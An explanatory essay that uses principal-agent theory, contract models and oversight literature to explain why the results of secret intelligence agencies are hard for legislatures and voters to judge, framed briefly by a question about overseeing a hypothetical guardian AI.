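# Why the results of secret agencies are hard to judge, and whether a guardian AI would be harder

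## Principals, agents and work done in secret

Intelligence and security agencies are public bodies that collect secret information, guard people and places, catch spies and sometimes interfere in the affairs of other countries. Much of this work is preventive and succeeds when an attack, a betrayal or a surprise does not happen. Elected governments fund it with taxes, so someone outside the agency has to decide whether the work is worth the money, usually without seeing much of it. The same difficulty may arise with a guardian AI, a hypothetical, very capable AI system whose job would be to protect humanity from catastrophe.

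Suppose the director of a security service appears before the legislative committee that sets her budget. She reports a quiet year, with no attacks, and asks for ten percent more money. The committee would like to reward success, but a quiet year fits several histories. Her officers may have broken up six serious plots. There may have been no plots. The plotters may have been incompetent, or the police or a suspicious shopkeeper may have stopped them, or a plot may be under way that nobody has noticed. The request tells the committee little, because the director could have made the same one after a bad year, on the ground that the attack proved the danger. To judge it properly, the committee would need to know:

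- what threats the country faced, including those the service missed;
- what the officers did with last year's money, and how each operation ended;
- how many attacks would have happened without them;
- whether the director and her staff are any good at the job;
- what the extra ten percent would buy, and whether the border police could prevent more harm with it.

Real hearings leave most of these questions unanswered. Gaskarth (2020), in *Accountability and Intelligence*, describes British agency heads who defend their budgets, deflect criticism and seek more powers, while the effectiveness of their organizations remains "a mystery". Market competition doesn't test these agencies either. A 2011 chapter from the National Academies, the American scientific advisory bodies, points out that firms must adapt to competition or fail, whereas government agencies are hard to close because some interest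 group or elected official will always resist.

### The vocabulary of delegation

Economists treat the committee's problem as a case of delegation. A principal is a person or body that has someone else, the agent, do work on its behalf. Here the principal is the public, its legislature or its government, and the agent (not in the sense of a spy) is the agency or one of its officers.

Laffont and Martimort (2001) explain in *The Theory of Incentives I* that delegation causes trouble only when the agent wants something different from what the principal wants and also knows something the principal does not. People who share a goal only need to pass information to each other. If their goals differ but nothing is private, the principal can write a contract that controls the agent perfectly. Secret agencies easily meet both conditions, and the difference in goals need not come from bad intent.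 An officer may want a quiet life or a bigger department, or may sincerely care more about public safety than about the government's rules.

Private information creates two main problems. Moral hazard is the agent's temptation to slack or serve itself because the principal cannot see its actions. Adverse selection is the principal's difficulty in telling good agents from bad ones, before or after appointing them. Peter Wright, a counter-espionage officer in MI5, Britain's domestic security service, seems to have presented both. Stella Rimington, who later ran the service, remembered him as obsessive and "above all" lazy, a man who took cases off colleagues, did interviews that he never wrote up, and refused to release files that others needed. She found it hard to explain why he kept his job for so long. His colleagues could see all this, but taxpayers could not, and they would not have known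 what a competent spy-catcher looked like anyway. As the economist Kenneth Arrow put it, in a passage quoted by Laffont and Martimort, a principal who picks an agent for specialized knowledge "can never hope to completely check the agent's performance".

Even a principal who knows everything may be unable to prove it to others. In contract theory, a fact is verifiable if a third party, typically a court, can establish it. CORE Econ's textbook chapter *Market successes and failures* treats both actions that the principal cannot observe and actions that no court can verify as sources of moral hazard. For secret work, a broader definition is more useful, in which a fact is verifiable if someone other than the agent can check it. A minister and an agency head may both know that an operation failed, while voters have no way to check either account. This problem also affects good agencies, since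 a service that stopped six plots may be unable to prove it without exposing its informers.

### The action, the result and what would have happened otherwise

The committee in the example may not know what the officers did, such as whom they followed, whom they paid and whether they turned up. The agency may also hide a recorded result from the committee, such as whether a raid found explosives or an empty apartment. The missing counterfactual, which is what would have happened without the agency's work, is not on record anywhere because nobody observed it, including the agency.

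A security clearance gives a person permission to read secret material. A cleared overseer is a legislator, judge, inspector or board member who holds a clearance on the public's behalf. Cleared overseers can examine a service's actions and results by reading files and questioning witnesses, but they cannot observe the counterfactual, which is what would have happened if the service had not acted. Suppose an overseer reads everything and confirms that the service broke up ten plots last year. The expected number of attacks prevented is the sum, over the ten plots, of the chance that each would have ended in an attack if left alone. The director could truthfully report ten disrupted plots whether the plotters were fantasists or competent. If they were fantasists with a 5 percent chance each, the expected number of attacks prevented is half an attack, and if they were competent, with an 80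 percent chance each, it is eight.

Access does help in estimating *q*. A file that documents working detonators supports a higher figure than a file of boastful messages. But the figure remains an estimate, and it rests partly on files that the agency's own officers wrote. The sum also leaves out deterrence, since people who never began to plot because they expected to be caught generate no file.

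Even when judging actions and results, overseers with security clearance depend on what has been recorded. British agencies need a ministerial warrant for each intrusive surveillance operation at home, but abroad they can work under class authorizations, which cover whole categories of activity. Gaskarth cites a finding by Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee that the agencies do not all keep detailed records of what they do under these authorizations. The Aspin–Brown commission, which reviewed US intelligence agencies in 1996, heard that officers were growing wary of writing things down because overseers might later read them. Its chapter *Accountability and Oversight* lists this among the possible drawbacks of close supervision. Those under suspicion also decide which secrets their judges may see, which the political theorist Rahul Sagar calls the gatekeeper problem.

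Secrecy hides an agency's actions and results, but preventive work is hard to judge even when it is done in the open, because nobody can observe what would have happened without it. Police departments, which work largely in the open, have this difficulty. *The Problem of Defining Agency Success* (Wilson, 1993) argued that the police are not necessarily to blame when robberies rise in a city, or responsible when they fall. Response times and arrest rates are often used instead, but they measure what the police do, which may have no connection with how safe anyone is. Wilson also argued that police budgets mostly reflect past funding and the state of the city's finances. He recommended working on a small scale, by recording the condition of one neighborhood, trying something, and recording its condition again. That method is hard to apply to a service that guards a whole country against rare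 events.

### Four kinds of organization

Secret work also comes in different kinds. James Q. Wilson, the American political scientist who wrote that police paper, sorted government agencies in his book *Bureaucracy* (1989) by whether managers can see what their front-line staff do all day, and whether they can see what changes in the world because of it. This gives four kinds of organization. The last column below extends his grid to secret tasks.

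| Kind | Managers see the work | Managers see the outcome | Open example | Secret work that fits best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Production | Yes | Yes | Tax collection | Routine interception of communications |
| Procedural | Yes | No | An army in peacetime | Guarding; long-range analysis |
| Craft | No | Yes | Forest rangers | Covert action; informers whose reports others can check |
| Coping | No | No | Police patrol, teaching | Informers whose reports nobody can check |

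Intelligence collection alone falls into several categories. A manager at an interception station can count hours worked and messages decoded, so the work resembles production if a decoded message counts as the outcome. If the outcome is a wiser decision by a minister, the station is a procedural organization. An officer who meets an informer in a foreign city works unobserved and writes the only account of the meeting. If the informer reports that a ship will sail on Tuesday, the agency can check whether it does. It may never be able to check a report on what a dictator privately intends.

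A supervisor can read every draft of an analysis and follow its reasoning, and later events show whether some of the judgments were right. *Intelligence failures*, a paper that applies the economics of organizations to American intelligence, discusses one such judgment, the belief that Saddam Hussein had kept weapons of mass destruction, which was clearly wrong after the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Warnings are harder to judge. If a government acts on one and the attack does not come, the warning may have been right and helped prevent the attack, or it may have been wrong.

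Covert action is the attempt to influence events abroad while hiding who is behind it. The work happens far from any supervisor, but everyone can see whether a coup succeeds. That makes it craft work, although the coup might have succeeded without foreign money. Guarding is the reverse, because anyone in charge can check that the sentry is awake and the door is locked, but an undisturbed night is very little evidence of whether either was needed.

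Wilson expected managers to behave differently in each cell of the grid. Managers who see only the work supervise procedure closely and lose sight of its purpose. Those who see only the outcome have to rely on professional pride and a sense of mission to govern conduct in the field. But the grid describes what managers see from inside the organization. Outsiders see less, so nearly every secret agency looks to them like a coping organization, where neither the work nor the outcome can be observed.

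### Who sees what

A chain of principals links the public to an agency's officers. The public elects a legislature and, directly or indirectly, an executive. The executive appoints an agency head, who directs the officers. Everyone between the public and the officers is an agent of those above and a principal to those below.

The agency head can in theory see any file, but in practice she depends on what subordinates choose to write down and pass up. Presidents and ministers know the operations they personally approve. An American president must sign a "finding" for each covert action, and British ministers sign surveillance warrants. But they are imperfect judges of the results because, as Gaskarth notes, ministers set the policy and are implicated in the operations. Since Britain's Investigatory Powers Act of 2016, a judicial commissioner must also approve such warrants, within three working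 days if the agency has already acted in an emergency. The commissioner therefore usually judges the case for an action before it has produced any results.

Legislatures see less, and most legislators see almost nothing. In the American system that *Accountability and Oversight* described in 1996, one committee in each chamber stood in for all the other members and for the public. The law required the president to keep both committees "fully and currently informed", including about significant failures, but did not define "significant". The committees learned of covert actions after the president had approved them and could not veto them, though they could cut off funding in later years. Members served for at most eight years, and many left just as they were beginning to master the subject. The British committee has had less access. The government refused to let it question middle-ranking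 and junior officials about Britain's conduct in the war on terror, and the committee concluded that it could not provide full scrutiny.

The public sees the least of an agency's work. In 1996 Americans could not officially learn even the total they spent on intelligence, though the government has since begun to publish it. Citizens mostly depend on leaks, court cases, official releases and the word of cleared overseers, whose diligence they cannot check either. Clearance thus moves part of the problem from the agency to its overseers. Choosing better overseers helps only so far, because the people most competent to judge an agency are former insiders, whom outsiders have least reason to trust. Gaskarth calls this trade-off the "legitimacy-accountability paradox".

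### A strong claim and a weak one

The claim that the outcomes of secret work are hard to judge has a strong and a weak version. The strong version is that nobody can judge them at all. If so, a principal could not tell whether the work had succeeded even with full access or after thirty years, and budgets and promotions would depend on persuasiveness and luck. The weak version is that principals do judge outcomes, but late, incompletely and with bias.

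Most specialists write as if they held the weak view. Lester (2015), in *An Analytical Approach*, argues that secret work worsens an information imbalance present in every representative government, and that oversight has corrected it with varying success but will never correct it fully. Although Gaskarth stresses mystery, he describes British scrutiny as almost entirely retrospective, prompted by leaks, policy errors and surprise attacks. This means people do reach verdicts, but after the event and mainly on failures. The Aspin–Brown commission thought congressional oversight had mostly worked well. Yet when witnesses said oversight was making officers timid, the commission admitted in *Accountability and Oversight* that it had no reliable way to evaluate the complaint. To do so, it would have had to know how the same officers would behave without oversight.

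The public record could make secret agencies look worse or better than they are. People see attacks but often do not hear about foiled plots, and witnesses complained to the commission that the committees' public statements were almost always negative. But the commission observed that the agencies had made the most substantive disclosures on their own initiative, including photographs from the first spy satellites and decoded Soviet messages about espionage in America. An agency that chooses which files to open has an incentive to start with the flattering ones. There is no reason to expect these two biases to cancel out.

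The strong claim is easier to test because it includes the words "at all", so one well-documented case in which opened files overturned a claimed success would refute it. Its defenders could then limit the claim to prevention and deterrence, where judging success depends mostly on what would have happened otherwise and files are least conclusive. Almost no single case could refute the weak claim, so testing it means finding out how long verdicts take, which kinds of secret work they cover, and whether they are too favorable or too harsh to the agencies.

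## What incentive theory predicts when results are hidden

A committee that cannot watch its agency's officers could try paying for results instead, for example by promising the director a bonus or a larger budget for every year without an attack. Economists have studied such contracts since the 1970s, and their models show how much the committee would have to observe for the promise to work.

### Paying for evidence of effort

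In the model that Holmström (1979) set out in *Moral hazard and observability*, an agent chooses how hard to work, and nobody else sees the choice. Effort and luck together produce a result, which the principal and the agent both see. The agent dislikes effort and also dislikes risk. A flat wage would spare the agent any risk but give no reason to work. Pay that rises and falls with the result gives a reason to work, but it also punishes bad luck, and the agent will want compensation for that. The best contract balances the two. For a principal who doesn't mind risk, it satisfies

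1/*U*′(*s*) = λ + μ × (*f*ₐ / *f*)

Here *s* is the pay for a given result, and *U*′(*s*) is what one more unit of money is worth to the agent. That value falls as pay rises, so the left side of the equation rises with pay. On the right, *f* is the probability of the result, and *f*ₐ is how much that probability changes when the agent works a little harder. The ratio *f*ₐ/*f* measures how strongly the result suggests that the agent worked. The constant λ sets the general level of pay, and μ, which Holmström proved to be positive, sets how much pay should vary with that evidence.

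Holmström then concluded that a further signal, such as a supervisor's report, should affect pay if and only if it gives information about effort that the result does not. One of his examples is a repairman whose pay depends on how long a machine runs. If the machine can also fail because of a part he doesn't control, both sides gain from finding out which part broke, and he should earn more when that part caused the failure. The signal can be very noisy and still help, so even casual supervision has some value.

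Economists call this the informativeness principle, and *The informativeness principle without the first-order approach* describes it as the result they believe to be the most robust in this literature. But the principle implies only that a signal has some value, not how much, and it ignores the cost of collecting the signal. Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb describe cases in which the gain from more precise signals falls towards zero. The model also assumes that the principal and the agent both see the signal, which is often untrue in secret work.

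### A bonus for calm years

Suppose that for an agency head, the effort of working properly is as unwelcome as losing 1 unit of pay a year, and that it raises the chance of a year without an attack from 98 to 99 percent. The committee sees only whether an attack happened, so it offers a bonus *B* for a year without one and nothing otherwise. She expects a net benefit of 0.99*B* − 1 if she works and 0.98*B* if she idles. She will work only if the increase in her expected bonus, 0.01*B*, is at least 1, so the bonus has to be at least 100.

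This is a bad deal for the committee. It pays an average of 99 a year for effort that costs the director 1, and she would still collect the bonus in 98 years out of 100 if she idled. Paying for calm is worthwhile only if an attack does more than 9,900 units of damage. If the committee could see her effort, it would pay her 1, and the arrangement would be worthwhile whenever an attack did more than 100.

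A calm year is only weak evidence of effort. In Holmström's ratio, it scores about +0.01 and an attack scores −1, so an attack is about a hundred times stronger as evidence of idleness than a calm year is as evidence of effort.

With a better signal, the bonus can be much smaller. Suppose an inspector visits unannounced, and a director who works always passes while an idle one fails half the time. If the committee pays the bonus only when the year is calm and the director passes, a director who works collects it with probability 0.99 and an idle one with probability 0.49. The bonus then has to be only 2. It would also have to be 2 if the committee ignored attacks and paid whenever the director passed, so requiring a calm year adds almost nothing.

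Holmström noted that even a tiny chance of inspection is enough to deter misconduct if the inspection reveals the agent's action exactly and the principal can set the penalty as high as it likes. For a secret agency, this might mean a judge who opens a few files at random. But the judge would have to make no mistakes, and a real government may be unwilling or unable to impose such high penalties.

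Heavy penalties could also make the original contract work. The committee could pay the director 2 in a calm year and fine her 98 after an attack. Her expected pay would then be 1 if she worked, which covers her effort, and 0 if she idled. This fits Harris and Raviv (1979), who showed that the principal gains nothing by monitoring an agent who is indifferent to risk, because a suitable contract based on results already solves the problem. Few directors are indifferent to risk, though, and most could not pay a fine 98 times the amount that covers a year of their effort.

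Biais, Mariotti and colleagues (2008), in *Accident Risk, Limited Liability and Dynamic Moral Hazard*, make the same point about industrial accidents, medical errors and bad bank loans. Nobody can make a manager pay the full cost of a disaster, so it is hard to give managers enough reason to prevent one. In *Large Risks, Limited Liability, and Dynamic Moral Hazard*, Biais, Mariotti and colleagues (2010) derive a contract in which a firm invests only after a long enough stretch without losses, and pays the manager only if the stretch continues. One loss suspends the pay, further losses stop investment, and repeated losses shrink the firm. A legislature would struggle to apply this rule to a security service, because cutting the service after several attacks might leave the public less safe.

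All these contracts depend on the committee learning about failures. It will usually learn of a bombing, but only the service may know that a foreign power has recruited one of its officers or broken its codes. If the bonus is based on the director's own report, she can report a calm year every year. She then gets 100 whether she works or not, and idling saves her 1, so the bonus gives her no more reason to work than a flat wage would.

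Holmström considered a similar case in a footnote on accident insurance, where the insurer learns of a loss only if the customer reports it. A driver will keep quiet about a dent that costs less than the deductible, the part of the loss the customer has to pay. But a driver with a wrecked car will report it, because the insurer pays most of the bill. An agency head who has lost a network of informers usually gains nothing by reporting it. The committee could reward her for reporting bad news honestly, but then failure would hurt her less and she would have less reason to prevent it. Dye and Sridharan (2005), in *Moral Hazard Severity and Contract Design*, study an agent whom the principal has to pay both for working and for reporting honestly. They find that in this setting, whether a signal belongs in the contract depends on the severity of the conflict between principal and agent as well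 as on the signal's informativeness.

### How many calm years it takes

Instead of paying bonuses, the committee might use the record to decide which agency or director to keep. Holmström expected long relationships to help, because luck matters less over many repetitions and bad conduct becomes easier to detect. But when attacks are rare, it takes a very long time to accumulate enough repetitions.

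A committee might oversee either of two agencies, a better one that lets an attack through in 1 percent of years or a worse one that does so in 2 percent. It doesn't know which it has and starts with even odds. Each year without an attack multiplies the odds in favor of the better agency by 0.99/0.98, or about 1.01. Reaching odds of 20 to 1 takes about 295 calm years, since (0.99/0.98)²⁹⁵ ≈ 20. One attack doubles the odds in favor of the worse agency, because an attack is twice as likely under it, and undoing that takes about 68 more calm years.

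Even the better agency has only about a 5 percent chance of 295 calm years in a row. In a typical century it has 99 calm years, which multiply the odds in its favor by about 2.7, and one attack, which halves them. The odds therefore improve by a factor of only about 1.37 per century. On average, the committee would wait about 960 years for the odds to first reach 20 to 1.

The wait depends mostly on how rare failures are:

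| Attack rate, better and worse agency | Calm years to reach 20 to 1 | Calm years to undo one attack |
|---|---|---|
| 10% and 20% | about 25 | about 6 |
| 1% and 2% | about 295 | about 68 |
| 0.1% and 0.2% | about 2,990 | about 690 |

In every row the worse agency is twice as bad. A principal can compare two agencies fairly quickly on something that often goes wrong, such as decoding errors, but the events that matter most to the public are usually the rarest.

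These figures assume that each agency's attack rate stays constant, that years are independent, and that the committee knows the two possible rates and sees every attack. Most of these assumptions make the committee's job look easier than it is. Directors leave after a few years, and enemies come and go. If the threat halves, the worse agency will have the record that the committee expected of the better one. Attacks may also come in waves, which would make two attacks in two years weaker evidence than the calculation implies. It may still be sensible for the committee to fire a director after one attack, because 2 to 1 odds against her can be reason enough, but it will often fire a good one.

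### Sagar's gatekeeper problem

Sagar (2009), in *Who Holds the Balance?*, argues that secrecy also hinders attempts to look beyond the count of attacks by reading the files. He discusses how democracies trade civil liberties for security, using the example of an imaginary country called Peacestan. Its government announces that a neighbor, Warstan, may be about to invade, and that only curfews can meet the threat. When citizens ask for the evidence, the government says that publishing it would expose its sources and help Warstan hide its next plan. Then newspapers, citing intelligence reports, write that Warstan's army has been ordering industrial chemicals and gas masks. People panic and accept the curfew.

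Sagar distinguishes two judgments. A "first-order" judgment is about how serious the threat is and what would counter it. A "second-order" judgment is about how much harm would come from publishing the evidence for the first. His argument then runs as follows:

1. To decide whether the curfew is worthwhile, citizens need to know how likely an invasion is and whether a curfew would help to deter it.
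2. Some of the evidence has to stay secret, so somebody must sort what the public may see from what it may not. This person or body is the gatekeeper.
3. Democracies usually give that job to the executive. Anyone may have an opinion about Warstan, but without the executive's cooperation it may be an uninformed one.
4. Citizens who suspect the government of exaggerating need the secret evidence to find out, and only the government can release it.
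5. A government that did exaggerate has a reason to refuse. It can claim that publication would harm security, which is also what an honest government would claim if the danger were real.

The gatekeeper can also mislead people without lying. In the example, the public hears about gas masks because somebody chose to disclose that information. Sagar says Peacestan would react differently if it knew that Warstan was collecting party masks.

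Customers can treat a firm's silence as a bad sign, because a firm with good test results would normally publish them. Citizens can infer less from a secret agency's silence, because the agency has a legitimate reason to keep even its successes secret. Sagar considers whether citizens should distrust everything they cannot check, and answers that they would then be ignoring the government's estimates without having any credible ones of their own.

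Sagar also does not think that a different gatekeeper would solve the problem. The law professor Bruce Ackerman proposed giving opposition parties a majority on oversight committees, with immediate access to all documents. Sagar replies that legislators tend to defer to the executive in a crisis, and that officials who depend on the committee's support have a motive to mislead it. An independent regulator would also have to work in secret, so citizens would have to trust the regulator instead. Courts have the same difficulty. By Sagar's account, the American court that reviews domestic intelligence surveillance had until recently refused only one of more than 10,000 applications. Outsiders cannot tell whether that is because the applicants were careful or because the judges were compliant.

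Sagar concludes that the right balance between security and liberty may become clear only after more information is public, but the executive controls what gets declassified. A new government may open its predecessor's files, or it may keep them closed to protect the state's credibility or avoid setting a precedent that its successors could use. Whistleblowers can reveal abuses much sooner, but they break the law by doing so, and anonymous leakers can choose documents that favor their own side. Even when the facts come out, people may disagree along party lines about whether the government's actions were justified. Elections are a crude way to settle this, because voters are also choosing who will govern next. Sagar suggests a panel drawn at random from qualified people, with the power to praise and blame but not to punish, in the hope that parties would then have less reason to capture it.

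The argument shows that citizens can never rule out abuse by a gatekeeper, but abuse may still be rare, and Sagar accepts that some institutions limit it better than others. The argument also supports the weak claim about secret work better than the strong one, since he expects that some of this work will eventually be judged. But even open files could not show whether Warstan would have invaded without the curfew.

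### Officers who care about the mission

Most of these models assume that agents work only for money. *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (Holmström, 2016) describes how Holmström's research moved from a narrow focus on pay to agents who divide their effort among several tasks and firms that motivate people in other ways. Many intelligence officers presumably want to prevent attacks even without extra pay, which weakens the case for a bonus.

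In *Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents*, Besley and Ghatak (2005) model a project that either succeeds or fails, with a probability of success equal to the agent's effort, *e*. Effort lowers the agent's payoff by *e*²/2. If the project succeeds, a motivated agent gets a personal benefit, θ, on top of any bonus, *b*. The agent's best choice is then *e* = *b* + θ, so motivation can replace the bonus one for one.

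Suppose success is worth π to the principal and, apart from any bonus, θ to the agent. If the agent has no attractive alternative job, the best bonus is (π − θ)/2, or zero if the agent cares more than the principal does. With π = 0.4, an agent who cares only about money gets a bonus of 0.2 and makes an effort of 0.2. An agent with θ = 0.2 gets a bonus of 0.1 and makes an effort of 0.3, and one with θ = 0.5 gets no bonus and makes an effort of 0.5. Among organizations with a mission, those that pay the lowest bonuses can therefore have the agents who work hardest.

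The same substitution works in the calm-year example. A director who would give 100 units to avoid an attack will work without a bonus, and one who would give 60 needs a bonus of only 40. This is the most promising answer to hidden results, because a director who cares about safety has a reason to work even if nobody, including the committee, ever finds out whether she did.

However, Besley and Ghatak assume that everyone can see what kind of person each agent is, so their model leaves out the adverse selection that makes secret agencies hard to run. A recruiter for a secret service cannot see this, because candidates who want a quiet life will also say that they care about the country. If nobody can check their later results, they may keep up the pretense for a whole career.

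Mission motivation also depends on agreement about the mission. In the model, an agent whose goals differ from the principal's gets less satisfaction from success and works less hard. In a secret service, there is also the risk that an officer will work very hard at a mission of his own, such as hunting for traitors whom his superiors don't believe exist. His effort would be useful only if somebody could see what he was working on.

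Besley and Ghatak warn that organizations whose staff all share a mission tend to resist change, and that staff at public agencies can lose motivation when a new government imposes different policies. Good jobs elsewhere can also make bonuses necessary again, because even a motivated agent may leave if the difference in pay is large enough.

As evidence, they cite studies finding that nonprofit hospitals use performance bonuses for managers less than commercial hospitals do. This fits the model but only weakly supports applying it to secret agencies, because hospital boards can see far more of what their managers achieve than taxpayers can see of what a spy service achieves.

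### Working for a reputation

People also work hard so that others will think well of them. An official with a fixed salary may hope for promotion, a better job later or the respect of colleagues. In economists' models of "career concerns", this hope can motivate the official as a bonus would, because future employers treat good results today as evidence of ability.

But reputation depends on the same evidence as a bonus. The committee in the earlier example thinks its agency is equally likely to be the better or the worse of the two. It puts the probability of having the better one at about 50.3 percent after a calm year and 33.3 percent after an attack. A director of the worse agency who could cut the risk of attack from 2 percent to 1 percent by working would raise her expected reputation by less than 0.2 percentage points. For that gain to be worth an effort of 1, she would have to value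 the difference between a perfect reputation and a hopeless one at almost 600. If she writes the only report of the result, she can protect her reputation without doing the work.

Reputation is a better incentive among people who see the work. But colleagues' low opinion of someone matters only if somebody acts on it, and Peter Wright kept his job at MI5 even though his colleagues thought poorly of him. Holmström points out that firms also worry about their reputation in the labor market, which is partly why they honor unwritten promises to reward good work. But outsiders thinking of joining a secret service would find it hard to learn whether it had kept such promises.

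### When watching makes the work worse

If the committee can't learn enough from results, it could watch the work itself. In Holmström's 1979 model, watching could never do harm, because the principal can write a contract in advance that leaves out any unhelpful signal. Prat (2005), in *The Wrong Kind of Transparency*, studies a principal who cannot write such a contract. She can only form an opinion of the agent's ability, and the agent wants that opinion to be as high as possible.

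Prat's abstract example fits an intelligence analyst well. In this version, half of the suspects an analyst reviews are plotters and the rest are harmless. Half of analysts are able and half are poor, and neither an analyst nor her boss knows which she is. An able analyst always gets evidence of a plot when there is one, but when the suspect is harmless, her evidence still points to a plot half the time. A poor analyst's evidence points to a plot half the time whether or not there is one.

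Suppose the boss expects honest verdicts, and sees both the verdict and, later, the truth. She will then draw these conclusions:

| Analyst's verdict | Truth | Probability that the analyst is able |
|---|---|---|
| Plotter | Plotter | 2/3 |
| Plotter | Harmless | 1/2 |
| Harmless | Plotter | 0 |
| Harmless | Harmless | 1/2 |

Whatever the truth turns out to be, an analyst looks at least as good for saying "plotter" as for saying "harmless". She will therefore say "plotter" even if her evidence suggests the suspect is harmless. Since every analyst does this, their verdicts are right only half the time, and the boss can't tell which analysts are good at the job.

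Now suppose the boss learns only whether the verdict was correct, perhaps from an auditor who doesn't reveal the verdict itself. A correct verdict raises the boss's estimate of the analyst's ability to 3/5, and a wrong one lowers it to 2/5. The analyst does best by following her evidence. Her verdicts are then right 5/8 of the time, and the boss also learns something about her ability.

The harm from the boss watching depends on how uneven the able analyst's skill is. If she wrongly flagged no more than a quarter of harmless suspects, analysts would still report honestly when watched, and watching would help the boss identify the good ones. In the original example, saying "plotter" is such a strong sign of ability that every analyst would say it, whatever she believed.

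Prat then considers a boss who doesn't always learn the truth. Conformity becomes more tempting, because only the fear of being wrong deters an analyst from saying what an able analyst would be expected to say. The less often the boss learns the outcome, the less closely she can watch the verdicts without encouraging conformity. Secret agencies seem especially prone to this problem. Because their results are so hard to see, overseers have good reason to examine the work itself, but analysts who expect that scrutiny may write what sounds competent instead of what they think.

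Some evidence comes from outside intelligence work. Prat cites a comparison of American funds in which pension funds did worse in the stock market than mutual funds, even though professionals monitored the pension funds more closely. Pension fund clients talk to managers about their strategy, while mutual fund investors mostly look at yearly returns. The result fits Prat's model, but the two kinds of fund may differ in other ways. Open-government laws also tend to allow secrecy while officials are making a decision. In Sweden, for example, citizens have no right to information about a public decision until the government implements it.

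The argument for secrecy fails when the agent has no private knowledge to suppress. Guards, for example, should stay awake and lock the door, so it is good if being watched makes them do so. The argument applies best to analysts, and to officers who decide which informers to believe. Even then, once an analyst has given a verdict, the boss may find it hard to keep a promise not to look, because reading it would reveal more about her. Secrecy also removes a protection against biased officials. In models of committees whose members care about their careers, *How Transparency Kills Information Aggregation* finds that openness can limit the influence of biased members but also loses information.

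Prat's advice to judge experts by whether they turn out to be right has its own problem when some mistakes do more harm than others. Fox and Van Weelden show in *Costly transparency* that a principal can then be worse off from learning the consequences of an expert's decision. Consider an analyst who thinks a threat has a 10 percent chance of being real. If she wants to be right as often as possible, she will dismiss it and be right nine times out of ten. But her government would want a warning if a missed attack would do more than nine times as much harm as a false alarm.

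## Models and evidence on voters who cannot see prevention

Voters cannot write contracts with a security agency. They elect a government, which decides how much to spend on prevention and on which methods, and they reward or punish it mainly at the next election. Political scientists have modeled how this affects security policy when voters can see some kinds of prevention but not others. Much of the evidence on how voters behave comes from floods, storms and other natural disasters, because governments publish what they spend on those.

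### Airport screening and informers

Bueno de Mesquita (2007), in *Politics and the Suboptimal Provision of Counterterror*, models a game between voters, a government and a terrorist organization. Apart from ordinary public services, the government can use its money in three ways. It can buy visible measures, each of which protects against one type of attack, as airport screening does against hijacking. It can pay for secret work, such as placing an informer inside a group, which helps against every type. Or it can divert the money to itself and its friends, which economists call rent-seeking. In outline, the game goes like this:

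1. Voters have requirements that a government must meet to win reelection, both for security and for other public services.
2. The government divides up the budget.
3. The terrorists choose how to attack, and switch away from methods that visible measures have made harder.
4. Voters see the visible measures and the public services, but not how the government split the rest of the money between secret work and itself. They then reelect it or replace it.

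Bueno de Mesquita concludes that electoral pressure makes the government spend more on visible measures than is best for public safety. The problem is worst when the government cares a lot about enriching itself, or cares less about terrorism than voters do.

A simple illustrative calculation, not taken from his paper, shows why sensible voters might want this. Suppose a dollar of honest secret work does 1.5 times as much good as a dollar of visible protection, but voters expect the government to divert 40 percent of any secret budget. A dollar in that budget then does 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 times as much good as a visible dollar, so voters do better by insisting on barriers and screening. If the government diverts a share *d*, the two dollars do equal good when 1.5 × (1 − *d*) = 1, or *d* = 1/3.

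An honest government has the same problem if voters can't tell that it is honest. It would get 1.5 from the secret dollar, but voters who expect 40 percent diversion will still demand the barrier. An auditor with a security clearance could change their minds by certifying that less than a third of the money was diverted, without revealing any operations. But the auditor would only check where the money went, and somebody would still have to guess that secret work was 1.5 times as useful.

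Bueno de Mesquita also finds that the problem gets worse as terrorists have more methods to choose from. A government with $60 million for visible defenses can spend $20 million against each of three methods, but only $10 million against each of six, and the terrorists need just one that works. An informer inside the group is useful whichever method they pick. The more methods there are, the more safety voters lose when money moves from informers to visible defenses.

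He suggests making reelection more valuable, for example by demanding less from the government in other public services. A government that can stay in power with fewer roads and clinics should have more money to spare in its next term, and so more to lose. Here is one way this could help, again with invented numbers. Suppose an attack would make the government lose office, and that the government would also mind the attack itself as much as losing $20 million. A further $1 million of secret work would cut the chance of an attack by 2 percentage points. If office is worth $20 million, an attack would be a $40 million loss, so the secret work saves the government an average of 0.02 × $40 million = $0.8 million, and it would rather pocket the $1 million. If office is worth $40 million, the loss is $60 million and the saving is $1.2 million, so the government pays for the secret work.

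Like a bonus for calm years, this remedy gets expensive when attacks are rare. Voters would also be paying with worse roads and clinics.

### Holmström and Milgrom's model of several tasks

Holmström's 1979 model gave the agent a single job. Bueno de Mesquita's argument draws on a later paper that he cites, *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), in which Holmström and Paul Milgrom studied agents who have several. In a simple version, an agent spends *t*₁ hours on a task that the principal can measure and *t*₂ hours on one that the principal can't. The agent earns α₁ for each hour of the first and α₂ for each hour of the second, and dislikes work according to the total number of hours. The payoff is

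α₁*t*₁ + α₂*t*₂ − *C*(*t*₁ + *t*₂)

where *C* is the cost of effort. An hour costs the agent the same whichever task it goes to, so every hour goes to the task that pays more. The agent will only do both if α₁ = α₂. But the principal cannot pay for something it can't measure, so α₂ has to be zero, and the only way to get any of the unmeasured work is to set α₁ to zero too and pay a fixed wage. This works if the agent is willing to put in some hours without a bonus. An officer who would happily split a 40-hour week between guarding a building and meeting informers would stop meeting informers if the agency paid even a small bonus for hours on guard.

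Holmström and Milgrom's result helps explain why so many jobs come with fixed pay even when some of the work is easy to measure. It also suggests that voters should reward visible security less. But in Bueno de Mesquita's model the government can divert any money it doesn't have to spend on visible security, so voters who stopped asking for barriers might get either more informers or a richer government. A fixed wage suits an agent who can be trusted to do a fair amount of work for its own sake, and these voters can't find out whether their government is such an agent.

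### Why voters might punish prevention

Suspicion of this kind can also lead to too little prevention, even when voters see what the government spends. *Preventing Prevention* (Gailmard and Patty, 2019) models elections in which only the politicians know their own motives. The voters are fully rational and are certain that the incumbent spends less on preventing disasters than would be good for them. They still reelect incumbents at very high rates and would punish one who spent more.

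An invented example shows how this can make sense. Half of politicians are public-spirited and half take kickbacks from contractors. A town needs new flood defenses half the time, and only the incumbent knows when. If public-spirited incumbents build only when the town needs the defenses and corrupt ones always build, then three quarters of incumbents build, and only a third of those are public-spirited. An incumbent who doesn't build is certainly public-spirited. A challenger has an even chance of being public-spirited, so voters replace incumbents who build and keep those who don't.

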